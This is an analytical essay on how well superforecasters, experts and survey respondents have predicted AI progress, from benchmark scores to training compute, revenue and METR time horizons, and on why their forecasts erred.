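These forecasters accounted for compounding but badly underestimated the speed of progress. They forecast MATH scores of roughly 13%, 21%, 31% and 52% for the four years from 2022 to 2025, whereas adding the first year's expected gain every year would have given only 30% by 2025. Their forecasts implied that the odds of success would roughly double every year. The actual odds rose almost fourteenfold in the first year, so the 2022 score was already close to their forecast for 2025.

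The jump was hard to predict from past scores. *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023*, which Steinhardt wrote the following month, lists the changes that produced it. Google had prompted Minerva to reason step by step, trained it on extra mathematical text, and used its most common answer from many attempts at each problem. The last change alone added almost 17 points.

Low pay may explain some of the error, since the average prize was only about $80 per person for each benchmark. Hypermind's website also limited how wide a range people could give. But Steinhardt separately paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good track record, about $2,500 to forecast MATH scores in 2026. The group gave only about a one-in-four chance of a score above 50.3%, even in 2026.

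### Steinhardt's own forecasts for 2023

In July 2022, Steinhardt forecast benchmark scores for June 2023 after an hour's discussion with his research group. The best MATH score had been rising by about 2.9 percentage points a month, a pace that would take it to 85%. But progress on other benchmarks had usually slowed after a large early gain, so he assumed 60% of the previous pace and arrived at 71%. He then raised his median to 73%, closer to the Metaculus forecast of 74%. His median for MMLU was 82%.

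The actual scores were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) places them at the 41st and 66th percentiles of his forecasts. Hypermind's medians when he made his forecasts, 64.1% and 72.5%, were both too low. Its MMLU median was even below the 74.2% that Steinhardt thought a developer could reach by combining the strengths of two existing models.

Steinhardt's MATH forecast was more accurate because it assumed that progress would slow. Extending the previous gains in a straight line would have given 85%, and assuming that the odds of a correct answer kept growing at the previous rate would have given about 88%. A forecaster who had learned from the first year never to assume a slowdown would have been 15 to 18 points too high.

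Two good forecasts are weak evidence of skill, and the contest's rules also affected the outcome. The rules for MATH excluded calculators and other tools, but a version of GPT-4 that could run code reached 84.3% soon after the deadline. Another method, which picked the best of many answers, would have added about ten points to the official record, but its developers had trained it on data the rules did not allow.

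*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* concludes from these contests that both AI experts and superforecasters systematically underestimated progress on benchmarks such as MATH. The evidence about experts is thin, and for the first year it consists mainly of Steinhardt's memory of what he and his colleagues expected. A year later he made two formal forecasts, one slightly too high and the other slightly too low. He suspects that experts forecast better when they write down numbers than in casual conversation.

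### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, 169 superforecasters and domain experts took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which covered AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it in four stages and rewarded participants for accuracy and for arguments that improved other people's forecasts. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had resolved.

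Four of these concerned measures of AI ability. Three were the best scores on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts. The fourth was the date an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which one did in July 2025. The probabilities each group gave to the actual outcomes come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

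| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If the first three rows show the chance of a score at least as high as the actual one, unbiased forecasts would average about 50% over many such questions. The experts averaged 30% and the superforecasters 12%. Because the same few models raised all three scores, the experts' average could easily be that low by chance, even if their forecasts were unbiased. The superforecasters' average is harder to attribute to chance, and they also thought Olympiad gold much less likely than the experts did.

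Some superforecasters seem to have started from outdated information. In the first stage, they gave only a 5% chance that the best MATH score in 2024 would exceed 55%. Minerva's score of 50.3% came out around the time those forecasts were due, and Steinhardt thinks some experts may have done better because they had heard about that result. The superforecasters later raised their forecasts substantially, but they were still too low.

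Forecasters in the same tournament sometimes expected too much change. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, but the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year. The superforecasters had expected 320,000 tonnes and the experts 600,000, which was 60 times the actual amount.

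The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology. This made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for climate technology. The experts' advantage on AI may therefore be partly due to a general optimism about technology that happened to be right for AI.

Across all 38 questions, individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that continued the current trend. The median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but there was no sign that it beat trend extrapolation. The simple rules did well partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen, so their overall accuracy does not show that extrapolation would have predicted the AI scores.

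### The survey of forecasts for 2025

The AI Digest survey was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and received forecasts from 421 people. Most of them expected fast progress. Besides RE-Bench, the survey covered four benchmarks scored as percentages. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real software problems, and Cybench has 40 tasks from hacking competitions. OSWorld tests everyday computer use, such as filling in a spreadsheet, and FrontierMath contains problems that typically take a mathematician hours.

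The first three columns of figures below come from Epoch AI. The last two express the expected and actual gains as doublings of the odds, assuming a maximum score of 1.82 on RE-Bench and 100% on the other benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Outcome | Doublings expected | Actual doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 2.6 | 1.8 |
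| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.6 | 3.1 |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 2.2 | 3.0 |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 5.0 | 5.1 |

On average, the forecasts were too low by a third of a doubling, or about six weeks of progress at the 2025 pace. The 80% ranges were also well calibrated. Depending on the benchmark, they contained the outcome for 70% to 87% of the respondents who gave one. The same people's forecasts of AI companies' revenue were much less accurate.

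The Cybench error is partly explained by an outdated starting figure rather than by underestimated growth. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025), in *AI 2025 Forecasts*, report that the survey gave the record as 35% because its organisers did not know that a US government institute had already measured 45%. If respondents had expected the same growth in the odds from 45%, their median forecast would have been about 71%. The outdated figure therefore accounts for about nine of the 20 percentage points by which the median was too low.

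The overall FrontierMath forecast of 40% was almost exactly right because two opposite errors offset each other. In late December, while the survey was open, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 24%. The median forecast before the announcement was lower than that score, even though respondents were predicting a year ahead. The median forecast after the announcement was somewhat too high.

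The starting points were also uncertain. OpenAI's 24% came from its own tests, while Epoch AI, whose tests determined the answer to the survey question, later measured at most about 19% for o3. On SWE-bench Verified, o3's announced score of 71.7% did not count under the survey's rules because o3 was allowed five attempts at each problem. The best score that did count at the end of 2024 was 62%.

Several forecasters who expected especially fast progress overestimated benchmark scores. *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%, according to the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*. On Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024), an early forecast from 15 users had a median of 65.7%, about 25 points too high. An Epoch AI analyst also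 expected FrontierMath scores to clearly exceed 50%, and says in retrospect that he read too much into o3's sudden jump.

Respondents who expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030 scored about as well overall on the benchmark questions as those who expected it later. Staff of the AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, did well overall. The project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that they did particularly well on Cybench, where progress was faster than the median forecast. They did worst where they had expected too much progress, which was on SWE-bench Verified for one of them and on RE-Bench for two.

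### The expert panel's forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute began its monthly Longitudinal Expert AI Panel in June 2025. The panel had 339 experts in its first three surveys: 76 computer scientists, 76 people in the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The institute also surveyed 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. It pays experts $2,000 for a full year of surveys and offers prizes for accuracy. The median expert spent 44 minutes on a survey of five or six questions, and the median superforecaster spent 90 minutes.

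The institute invited prominent people from each field, so the sample is broader than the AI Digest survey's, but not everyone accepted. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement in which concern about advanced AI is common, made up 14% of those invited and 28% of those who responded. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that giving their responses less weight did not meaningfully change the results.

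The median expert expected the best FrontierMath score to reach 75% by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. About 23% of experts expected at least 90%. Todd, who is on the panel, reports that the best score was already 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He had forecast 32% for the end of 2026 and 97% for 2030. His 2030 forecast was higher than most, but the best score passed his 2026 forecast about a year early.

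The 94% is not directly comparable with the forecasts, because the benchmark had changed. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* describes a new version, released in June 2026, that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that the corrections raised scores across the board. If every error had caused correct answers to be marked wrong, no model could have legitimately scored above 58% on the old version. Many of the errors were probably less serious, but an expert who forecast 75% may have been predicting a score that was harder to reach than it seemed.

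Even so, the experts' forecasts seem to have been too low. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro solved about half the problems on the old version, which the median member of the public had not expected until 2030. A further rise to 94% in the same year suggests that AI could also solve most of the remaining problems, whatever the exact effect of the corrections.

The panel's forecasts for LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of competitive programming problems, proved too low sooner. In a survey held between 20 November and 20 December 2025, the median expert expected the best score on its hard problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. Todd gives a higher figure of 53% for the end of 2025.

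That test had only 15 problems, as a reader pointed out in a comment on the institute's article. GPT-5.2 had solved five. The best earlier models had solved one each, and together they had solved three different problems. With so few problems, luck matters a great deal, and the 95% confidence interval for a score of five out of 15 is about 12% to 62%.

Luck also tends to raise the best score above the typical one. Suppose ten models take a test of 15 problems, and each has an independent 20% chance of solving each problem. Their average score will be about 20%, but there is an 83% chance that at least one model will solve five or more problems. The experts had to forecast the best score, so they should have allowed for this. If they instead estimated how well a typical leading model would do, they would tend to guess too low even if they understood AI progress perfectly.

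### How the errors compare with neglect of compounding

Errors in benchmark forecasts appear at first to match those expected from straight-line forecasts. Forecasts were much too low for MATH and LiveCodeBench Pro, where scores started near 7%, and too high for SWE-bench Verified, where scores started above 50%. Damping alone would have made the SWE-bench Verified forecast too low as well.

Benchmarks with scores in the middle of the scale fit this pattern less well. Straight-line forecasts are nearly correct in that range, but the actual forecasts were clearly too low for MMLU, which rose from 44% to 67.5% in the contest's first year, and for Cybench and OSWorld.

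*AI 2025 Forecasts* gives an earlier score for OSWorld, so the respondents' forecast can be compared with the past trend. The best result rose from 12.2% in April 2024 to 24.5% at the end of that year. Continuing that rise in a straight line would have given about 43% by the end of 2025, and continuing the growth of the odds would have given about 53%. Respondents forecast 60%, and the outcome was 72.6%. They expected progress to accelerate but underestimated how much. A July 2025 update altered most of the benchmark's tasks, so scores from before and after it may not be fully comparable.

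The expert panel's forecasts for LiveCodeBench Pro look more like damping. When the survey opened, the best score was one problem in 15, or 6.7%, and the median expert expected it to rise by about seven points by the end of 2026. If it then rose by seven points in each of the next four years, it would reach 43% by 2030. If the odds of solving a problem instead kept growing at the same rate, it would reach about 80%. The median forecast for 2030 was 33%, which is lower than even someone who ignored compounding would have expected. The experts were forecasting a slowdown, perhaps because they expected later problem sets to be harder.

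Starting scores and rates of progress therefore seem to explain more of these errors than neglect of compounding does. Todd is a partial exception because he admits misjudging small gains at low scores, which is close to ignoring compounding. But he gives another reason for his low forecasts. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast a rate halfway between the old trend and the new one, which was a reasonable hedge against a slowdown.

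### Whether the choice of benchmarks exaggerates the error

Forecasting questions are usually about benchmarks that matter to AI companies. Companies train models with those benchmarks in mind, so scores may rise faster than general ability. The 2021 contest gives some support to this concern, because progress fell short of the forecast only on its one measure of robustness, which received less commercial attention than language or mathematics.

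The 2025 survey provides evidence against the view that forecasts are too low because companies target the benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified was probably the most heavily targeted of the five benchmarks. Anthropic often put it first in its announcements of new models, and some people's jobs consisted of raising scores on it. But it was the only one of the five on which the median forecast was clearly too high. Targeting leads to underestimates only when forecasters fail to anticipate it, and these forecasters knew about it and, if anything, allowed too much for it. Their median forecast was 88%, slightly higher than the share of problems solved by at least one of the models Epoch AI had tested (87%).

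A company might also gain an unfair advantage by seeing the questions. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has the solutions to 237 of the 290 main problems in the old version. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* compares GPT-5.4 Pro's scores on those problems and on the ones whose solutions Epoch AI withheld. The model solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI has and 42% of the others. On a separate set of harder problems, it solved 55% of the ones OpenAI had never seen and 25% of the rest. Neither difference was statistically significant, so the results don't clearly show that access inflated the scores, although samples this small could miss a moderate effect.

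How benchmarks are designed and publicized can also bias the record of forecasts. Designers want a new test to be hard for current models, so scores start low and have plenty of room to rise. If scores then stay low for years, people may stop reporting them, and forecasts about the benchmark may never get much attention. Benchmarks with large gains attract articles about how wrong forecasters were. MATH has featured in many such articles since 2022, but few people remember the forecast for altered images.

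Timing adds another bias to any review of long-range forecasts. A score can pass the forecast for 2030 as early as 2026, showing that the forecast was too low, but nobody can show that a 2030 forecast was too high until the end of that year. The panel's FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro forecasts may well be typical of its work, but questions on which AI is progressing more slowly than expected cannot yet be counted as misses. The fairest records are those in which all questions shared a deadline that has now passed, as in the 2025 survey. In that survey, the median forecast was far too low on two benchmarks, about right on two and too high on one.

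Forecasting a broad index would make the results depend less on the choice of benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Epoch impact report 2025* describes an index that draws on more than three dozen benchmarks and requires at least four scores for each model. New tests can replace saturated ones, so the index has no fixed ceiling. It would still reflect the kinds of tasks that researchers can score automatically and that companies want their models to do well.

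## Forecasts of computing power and revenue

Training compute and revenue are a cleaner test of exponential growth bias than benchmark scores, because both have grown roughly exponentially for years and neither is close to a ceiling. A forecaster with the bias should underestimate both. However, AI companies rarely disclose how much compute they use, so outsiders have to estimate it. Revenue figures are usually run rates, meaning recent revenue scaled up to a full year, so one unusually good month can distort them.

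### The Metaculus tournament

In 2019 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy commissioned a set of AI forecasts from Metaculus, which offered prize money. The 111 questions were about outcomes six months to more than six years ahead, and 69 had resolved by June 2023. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) found no overall bias. The outcomes fell evenly across the forecast ranges, as they should if forecasts are neither too high nor too low.

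Forecasters made opposite errors that cancelled out. They underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated computing power and the number of papers in various fields of machine learning. They also slightly overestimated economic indicators, such as the market value of technology companies, but chance could explain that error.

The compute result seems to contradict the claim that people underestimate exponential growth, but Prieto doubts that the questions had much to do with AI. Some concerned the TOP500, a list of the world's fastest supercomputers, which mostly run numerical simulations. Some of the top machines did not have GPUs, the chips that developers use to train AI models. The six-month paper counts may also reflect conference deadlines more than growth in research. Most of the questions resolved before or soon after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, so they largely missed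 the boom that followed.

Forecasts about two years ahead were no less accurate than those less than a year ahead. This is only weak evidence against neglect of compounding, because the bias has little effect over two years unless growth is very fast. If growth is 40% a year, a forecast that ignores compounding completely will be only 8% too low after two years.

Forecasts that were too high tended to be much too high. The outcome was more likely to fall below the 10th percentile of such a forecast than between the 10th and the 50th. For a well-calibrated forecaster, the second range should contain four times as many outcomes as the first. About 30% of all forecasts did no better than spreading the probability evenly over the range of possible answers.

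### The 3.4-month doubling time

The best-known estimate of growth in AI computing power comes from OpenAI's *AI and compute* (May 2018), which put the doubling time for the largest training runs at 3.4 months. The compute used in these runs had grown more than 300,000-fold since 2012, whereas doubling every two years would have given a sevenfold increase. Amodei, then at OpenAI, and his co-author did not predict that the trend would last, but wrote that "as long as this trend continues" it was worth preparing for systems far beyond those of the day.

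*On AI and Compute*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says the trend at first seemed like evidence that powerful AI was closer than people thought. The post also discusses two critics, Ryan Carey and Ben Garfinkel. Carey (2018) argued in *Interpreting AI compute trends* that experiments growing this fast would soon become unaffordable.

The arithmetic supports Carey. If computing doubles every 3.4 months, it grows 11.5-fold a year. Even if each dollar buys about 50% more computing every year, the cost of the largest run must rise almost eightfold a year. At that rate, it would go from $10 million to $200 billion in less than five years.

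The trend did break, but growth continued at a slower rate that was still very fast. One team in the 2022 tournament worked out that the largest run of 2021 would have had to cost between $200 million and $1.5 billion to stay on trend. GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model of 2020, had cost about $4.6 million. The table combines the 2018 estimate, a later one for 2012–2022, and the latest figures from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated on 5 November.

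| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Compute of largest runs, 2012–2018 (OpenAI) | 11.5× | 3.4 months |
| Training compute, 2012–2022 (later estimate) | 4.3× | 5.7 months |
| Training compute of leading language models since 2020 | 5× | 5.2 months |
| Cost of training | 3.5× | 6.6 months |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5× | 9 months |
| Chip performance per dollar since 2023 | 1.49× | 1.7 years |

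A forecaster who applied OpenAI's doubling time from 2020 to 2026 would have expected compute to grow 2.4 million-fold. At the rate Epoch AI measured, it grew about 16,000-fold. The forecast would have been about 150 times too high, an error of more than seven doublings, even though the forecaster compounded the growth correctly.

OpenAI's choice of endpoint may have contributed to the difference. Its series ended with AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing system from 2017 that used an exceptional amount of compute for its time. Ending on an unusually high value makes a fitted trend steeper and the following years look flat. Some forecasters in 2022 thought that growth had stalled, partly because a new language model had cost about as much to train as AlphaGo Zero's successor, AlphaZero.

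### The cost of the largest training run

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, published a report on when AI developers could afford enough compute to build AI that would transform the economy. She assumed that the most expensive training run would cost $1 billion by 2025, which required spending to double about every six months. After that she expected spending to double about every two years, reaching $100 billion in 2040.

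Participants in the 2022 tournament expected far less. Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute compared their forecasts with Cotra's assumptions and Epoch AI's estimates. The superforecasters' median forecast for the cost of the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024 was $35 million, and the experts' was $60 million. Epoch AI's estimate for 2023 was already $60 million. About a third of these experts worked in fields other than AI or existential risk, so their forecast is weak evidence of what AI researchers expected.

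If the cost of the largest run grew 3.5-fold a year from $60 million in 2023, it reached about $210 million in 2024 and $735 million in 2025. On these rough figures, the superforecasters' forecast was 2.6 doublings too low and the experts' was 1.8 too low, though both were made only about two years ahead. Cotra's forecast, made five years ahead, was less than half a doubling too high.

The superforecasters also expected spending to double only every 8.4 years between 2024 and 2050, which implies a cost of about $300 million in 2050. Neglecting compounding could produce a number like this. The low end of Epoch AI's range for annual spending growth was 34%. Adding 34% of an initial $35 million each year gives about $340 million by 2050, while compounding at 34% gives about $70 billion.

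The forecasters' written reasons suggest damping instead. According to Hadshar, one team wrote that training costs had been "stuck" at around $10 million for several years. Another cited Carey's argument that the 2018 trend was unaffordable, and a third expected cheaper computing and better algorithms to make costs level off after 2030. Carey's argument was sound, but it only ruled out growth at the old rate and did not justify expecting growth as slow as 9% a year.

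Participants also forecast the price of a fixed amount of computing. Neglecting compounding should lead people to predict prices that are too low, but in one team, five of eight forecasters relied on an outdated Wikipedia article and predicted prices higher than those already available. Cotra's starting point was also outdated. She used a chip that was about to be replaced, a rental price well above what large companies paid, and too low an estimate of how efficiently developers used their chips. In 2022 she raised her estimate of computing per dollar for 2025 almost tenfold.

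Cotra made a larger error about algorithms. Better algorithms let developers reach the same performance with less compute, and "effective compute" combines this gain with growth in compute itself. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares her assumptions with later measurements. Her growth rates for spending and computing per dollar were close, but she expected algorithms to become 30% more efficient each year, and they became about 200% more efficient. Effective compute therefore grew 10.7-fold a year rather than the 3.6-fold her assumptions implied. Over five years, that difference compounds to a factor of more than 200.

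About three quarters of the gap in growth rates, measured on a logarithmic scale, came from algorithms. Cotra had relied mainly on a study of how much compute researchers needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. That amount had halved every 16 months, a 68% annual gain in efficiency. She chose a slower rate because researchers can make faster progress on a narrow, well-defined task than on general abilities. That adjustment accounts for only about 30% of her error on algorithms. The rest came from relying on the AlexNet trend, because algorithms for the most advanced models improved much faster than those for an old and relatively easy task. Cotra had said she spent less time on this part of her model than on any other.

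### Whether the largest runs are still growing

Forecasts of the compute used in the largest training runs may now be too high. In February 2026, the AI Futures Project judged that no leading company had carried out a substantially larger training run than the one for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released a year earlier. It stressed that it was extremely uncertain because companies disclose so little. Other measures of compute were mostly growing as fast as *AI 2027* had predicted, so companies may have been using their new chips for other purposes.

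This does not necessarily conflict with Epoch AI's figure of fivefold growth a year, which is an average since 2020. Five years at that rate followed by a year without growth would still average 3.8-fold growth a year. The largest training run Epoch AI knows of, for xAI's July 2025 model Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations.

Growth in training compute may also slow because training runs may soon stop getting longer. Increasingly long runs have multiplied compute by about 1.4 a year since 2020, but Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile, and that leading models will reach this limit around 2027. If runs stopped getting longer, growth of five times a year would fall to about 3.6 times, unless developers added chips faster.

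Chip supply also limits growth in compute. The leading companies have increased their compute faster than the world total has grown by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI points out that once these companies use most of the world's AI chips, their growth will depend on total chip production. Sales of new computing power grew about sixfold in 2023 but have grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. A forecaster who expects growth in training compute to slow for these reasons is doing more than damping the trend out of habit.

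### Revenue in 2025

Respondents to the 2025 survey forecast the combined revenue run rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of the year. The median forecast, made only a year ahead, was $16 billion. The outcome was $30.4 billion, almost one doubling higher. Just 58% of respondents' 80% ranges contained the outcome.

An outdated starting figure explains part of the error. The organisers gave the companies' current total as $4.7 billion, but their number for OpenAI dated from August 2024. Epoch AI put the end-of-2024 total at about $6.4 billion. The middle row of the table shows what respondents would have forecast if they had started from that figure and expected the same growth.

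| | Starting revenue | Growth | Revenue at end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median forecast | $4.7 billion | 3.4× | $16 billion |
| Same growth from the updated figure | $6.4 billion | 3.4× | $21.8 billion |
| Outcome | $6.4 billion | 4.8× | $30.4 billion |

The outdated figure accounts for $5.8 billion of the $14.4 billion gap, and unexpectedly fast growth accounts for the other $8.6 billion. The two errors are about equal on a logarithmic scale.

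This calculation assumes that respondents treated $4.7 billion as the figure for December. A respondent who knew it was mostly from August would have been forecasting 3.4-fold growth over 16 months, or about 2.5-fold a year. In that case, the whole error would have come from the growth rate. Many respondents who explained their forecasts mentioned two- to threefold annual growth.

Cotra made a similar error, forecasting $17 billion. She suspects that the main problem was the survey's starting figure, which she had simply multiplied by the growth she expected. Because she had used this method, she concluded that her answer was not affected by her misreading of the question, which she had taken to ask for total revenue during 2025 rather than the December run rate, which would be higher. She had overestimated most of the benchmark scores, so her low revenue forecast did not reflect general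 pessimism about AI.

*AI 2027* came closer on revenue. It predicted that OpenAI would have a revenue run rate of $18 billion at the end of 2025, and the actual figure was about $20 billion. But it also predicted that leading companies would be worth $500 billion by June, and OpenAI did not reach that valuation until October.

### Revenue in 2026

Growth then accelerated. You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI’s most important number*, tracked the combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic.

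| Period | Revenue at start | Revenue at end | Annual growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $2.1 billion | $6.5 billion | 3.1× | 7.4 months |
| 2025 | $6.5 billion | $30 billion | 4.7× | 5.4 months |
| January to August 2026 | $30 billion | $105 billion | 7.5× | 4.1 months |

When customers buy access through a cloud provider, Anthropic records the full price as revenue and OpenAI records only its share. This difference makes Anthropic look larger by comparison, but it cannot explain growth this fast.

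By the end of October, Anthropic's run rate alone had reached about $81 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). OpenAI's had passed $40 billion in August. Unless it had fallen since then, the two companies' combined run rate was at least $121 billion. The next table compares these figures with forecasts that Todd and Cotra reported.

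| Forecaster | Quantity | Forecast | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | Largest company, September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion |
| Superforecasters | OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion | At least $121 billion |
| Cotra | OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, December 2026 | $110 billion | At least $121 billion |
| Todd | Leading AI companies, end of 2026 | $225 billion | At least $121 billion |

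Todd's forecast may be too high. If he meant mainly OpenAI and Anthropic, their combined revenue would have to rise by as much as 86% in the last two months of the year to reach it. Cotra's range is wide, from $60 billion at the 20th percentile to $300 billion at the 80th, so the result will probably fall inside it. She described her median of $110 billion as roughly a fivefold increase, but it is only 3.6 times the starting figure of $30.5 billion. Fivefold growth would have given about $150 billion.

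The companies had planned for slower growth. Epoch AI cites reports that OpenAI was budgeting for 2.2-fold growth in 2026 and that Anthropic expected fourfold growth or less. Anthropic started the year at $9 billion, so fourfold growth would have taken it to $36 billion. Budgets may be deliberately cautious, so these plans may not show what the companies' leaders thought most likely.

### Why the revenue forecasts were too low

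Neglect of compounding poorly explains the 2025 revenue forecasts. Respondents who expected revenue to grow "2-3× per year" were forecasting only one year, so they had nothing to compound. If respondents took the starting figure as current, damping does not fit the median forecast well either. The median implied 3.4-fold growth after a year in which revenue had grown 3.1-fold, which roughly continued the trend, but growth then accelerated.

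Combining the companies' revenue may have hidden part of the acceleration. In 2024 OpenAI's revenue grew from about $2 billion to $5.5 billion, and Anthropic's from about $100 million to $900 million. Applying their combined growth rate to 2025 gives about $20 billion. Applying each company's own growth rate gives about $23 billion, because Anthropic was growing faster and becoming a larger share of the total. Using the combined rate is the mistake in Levy and Tasoff's example of two savings accounts, and avoiding it would have closed about a third of the gap to the actual figure.

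Forecasts for 2026 look more like damping. The superforecasters' $90 billion and Cotra's $110 billion both imply slower growth than in 2025. A slowdown seemed natural, as You and Bye explain, because few technology companies with more than $1 billion in revenue double it in a year, and growth usually falls as products mature and markets fill up. OpenAI's own growth had slowed from more than tenfold in 2023 to threefold in 2024. The expectation was reasonable, but by August it had proved wrong, probably because AI agents for programming had become good enough to attract many more customers.

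Epoch AI had also found that Anthropic's revenue growth had slowed since July 2025, from tenfold a year to sevenfold. At that rate, revenue would have grown from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to about $46 billion by the end of October 2026, far below the actual $81 billion.

A forecaster who then switched to the faster trend would have overestimated revenue instead. Anthropic's reported run rate rose from $9 billion to $65 billion in the first seven months of 2026. Three more months at that pace would have taken it to about $150 billion by the end of October. TMTPost's *Anthropic：截至今年10月底，年化营收约为810亿美元* (2026) reports that the run rate reached $71 billion at the end of September and about $81 billion at the end of October. Ehsan's *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (2026) reports that Anthropic warned in the same filing that growth might slow sharply. Both extrapolations compound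 correctly, but for the end of October the slower one is 0.8 doublings too low and the faster one is 0.9 too high.

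## Forecasts of how long a task AI can complete

METR publishes a doubling time for its time horizons, so anyone forecasting a time horizon can start from a measured growth rate and only has to decide whether it will continue.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR timed people with relevant expertise on a set of computer tasks, then tested AI models on the same tasks. The original 170 tasks came from RE-Bench, HCAST (a broader collection covering software, cybersecurity and general reasoning) and a set of 66 short tasks that METR added. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reports that the time a task takes a human expert strongly predicts whether a model will succeed. Models often seem able to do each step but struggle to string many steps together.

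For each model, METR fits a logistic curve to the results. If a task takes a person time *t* and the model's 50% time horizon is *h*, the odds that the model succeeds are

(*h*/*t*)^*β*

where *β* measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the odds are even. An 80% success rate means odds of 4 to 1, so the 80% horizon is *h* divided by 4^(1/*β*).

According to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at a 50% success rate and 25 minutes at 80%. These figures imply a slope *β* of about 0.8 for the curve relating success rate to task length. On that curve, GPT-5 would complete about 94% of five-minute tasks and 26% of eight-hour tasks.

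The human completion times are for someone new to the project. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares a two-hour task to what a new hire or freelance contractor could do in two hours, and an employee who already knew the code might need much less time. Most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but with different time horizons, and expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

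METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line. In March 2025, the line implied that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* extrapolated this trend to predict that within five years AI would be able to do many software tasks that take a person a month.

Later estimates gave shorter doubling times. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt calculated separate doubling times for 2024 and 2025 in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*. On 20 November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues gave METR's latest estimate of the doubling time, 3.6 months, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

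| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| METR, March 2025 | 7 months | 3.3× |
| ryan_greenblatt, for 2024 | 185 days | 3.9× |
| ryan_greenblatt, for 2025 up to August | 135 days | 6.5× |
| METR, November 2026 | 3.6 months | 10× |

### Uncertainty about long tasks

The horizons of the best models are the hardest to measure, because METR has few long tasks and few people have completed them. When METR (2026) revised its task set in January, it had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but it had timed people on only five of them and estimated the times for the rest. It found that the trend depended somewhat on which tasks it included.

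In March 2026, METR listed the main sources of error in its horizon estimates (METR, 2026). It then had about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and the choice of tasks alone often made a horizon uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. The shape of the fitted curve also mattered, because a few failures on very easy tasks make it shallower, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% one. Fitting other reasonable curves reduced recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

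These errors make it hard to tell quickly whether growth has sped up. After a year, a horizon that doubles every 3.6 months is only about three times as long as one that doubles every seven. If the first and last measurements could each be wrong by a factor of two, the errors could hide that difference. After two years the difference is more than ninefold, which is much easier to detect.

### Cotra's forecast

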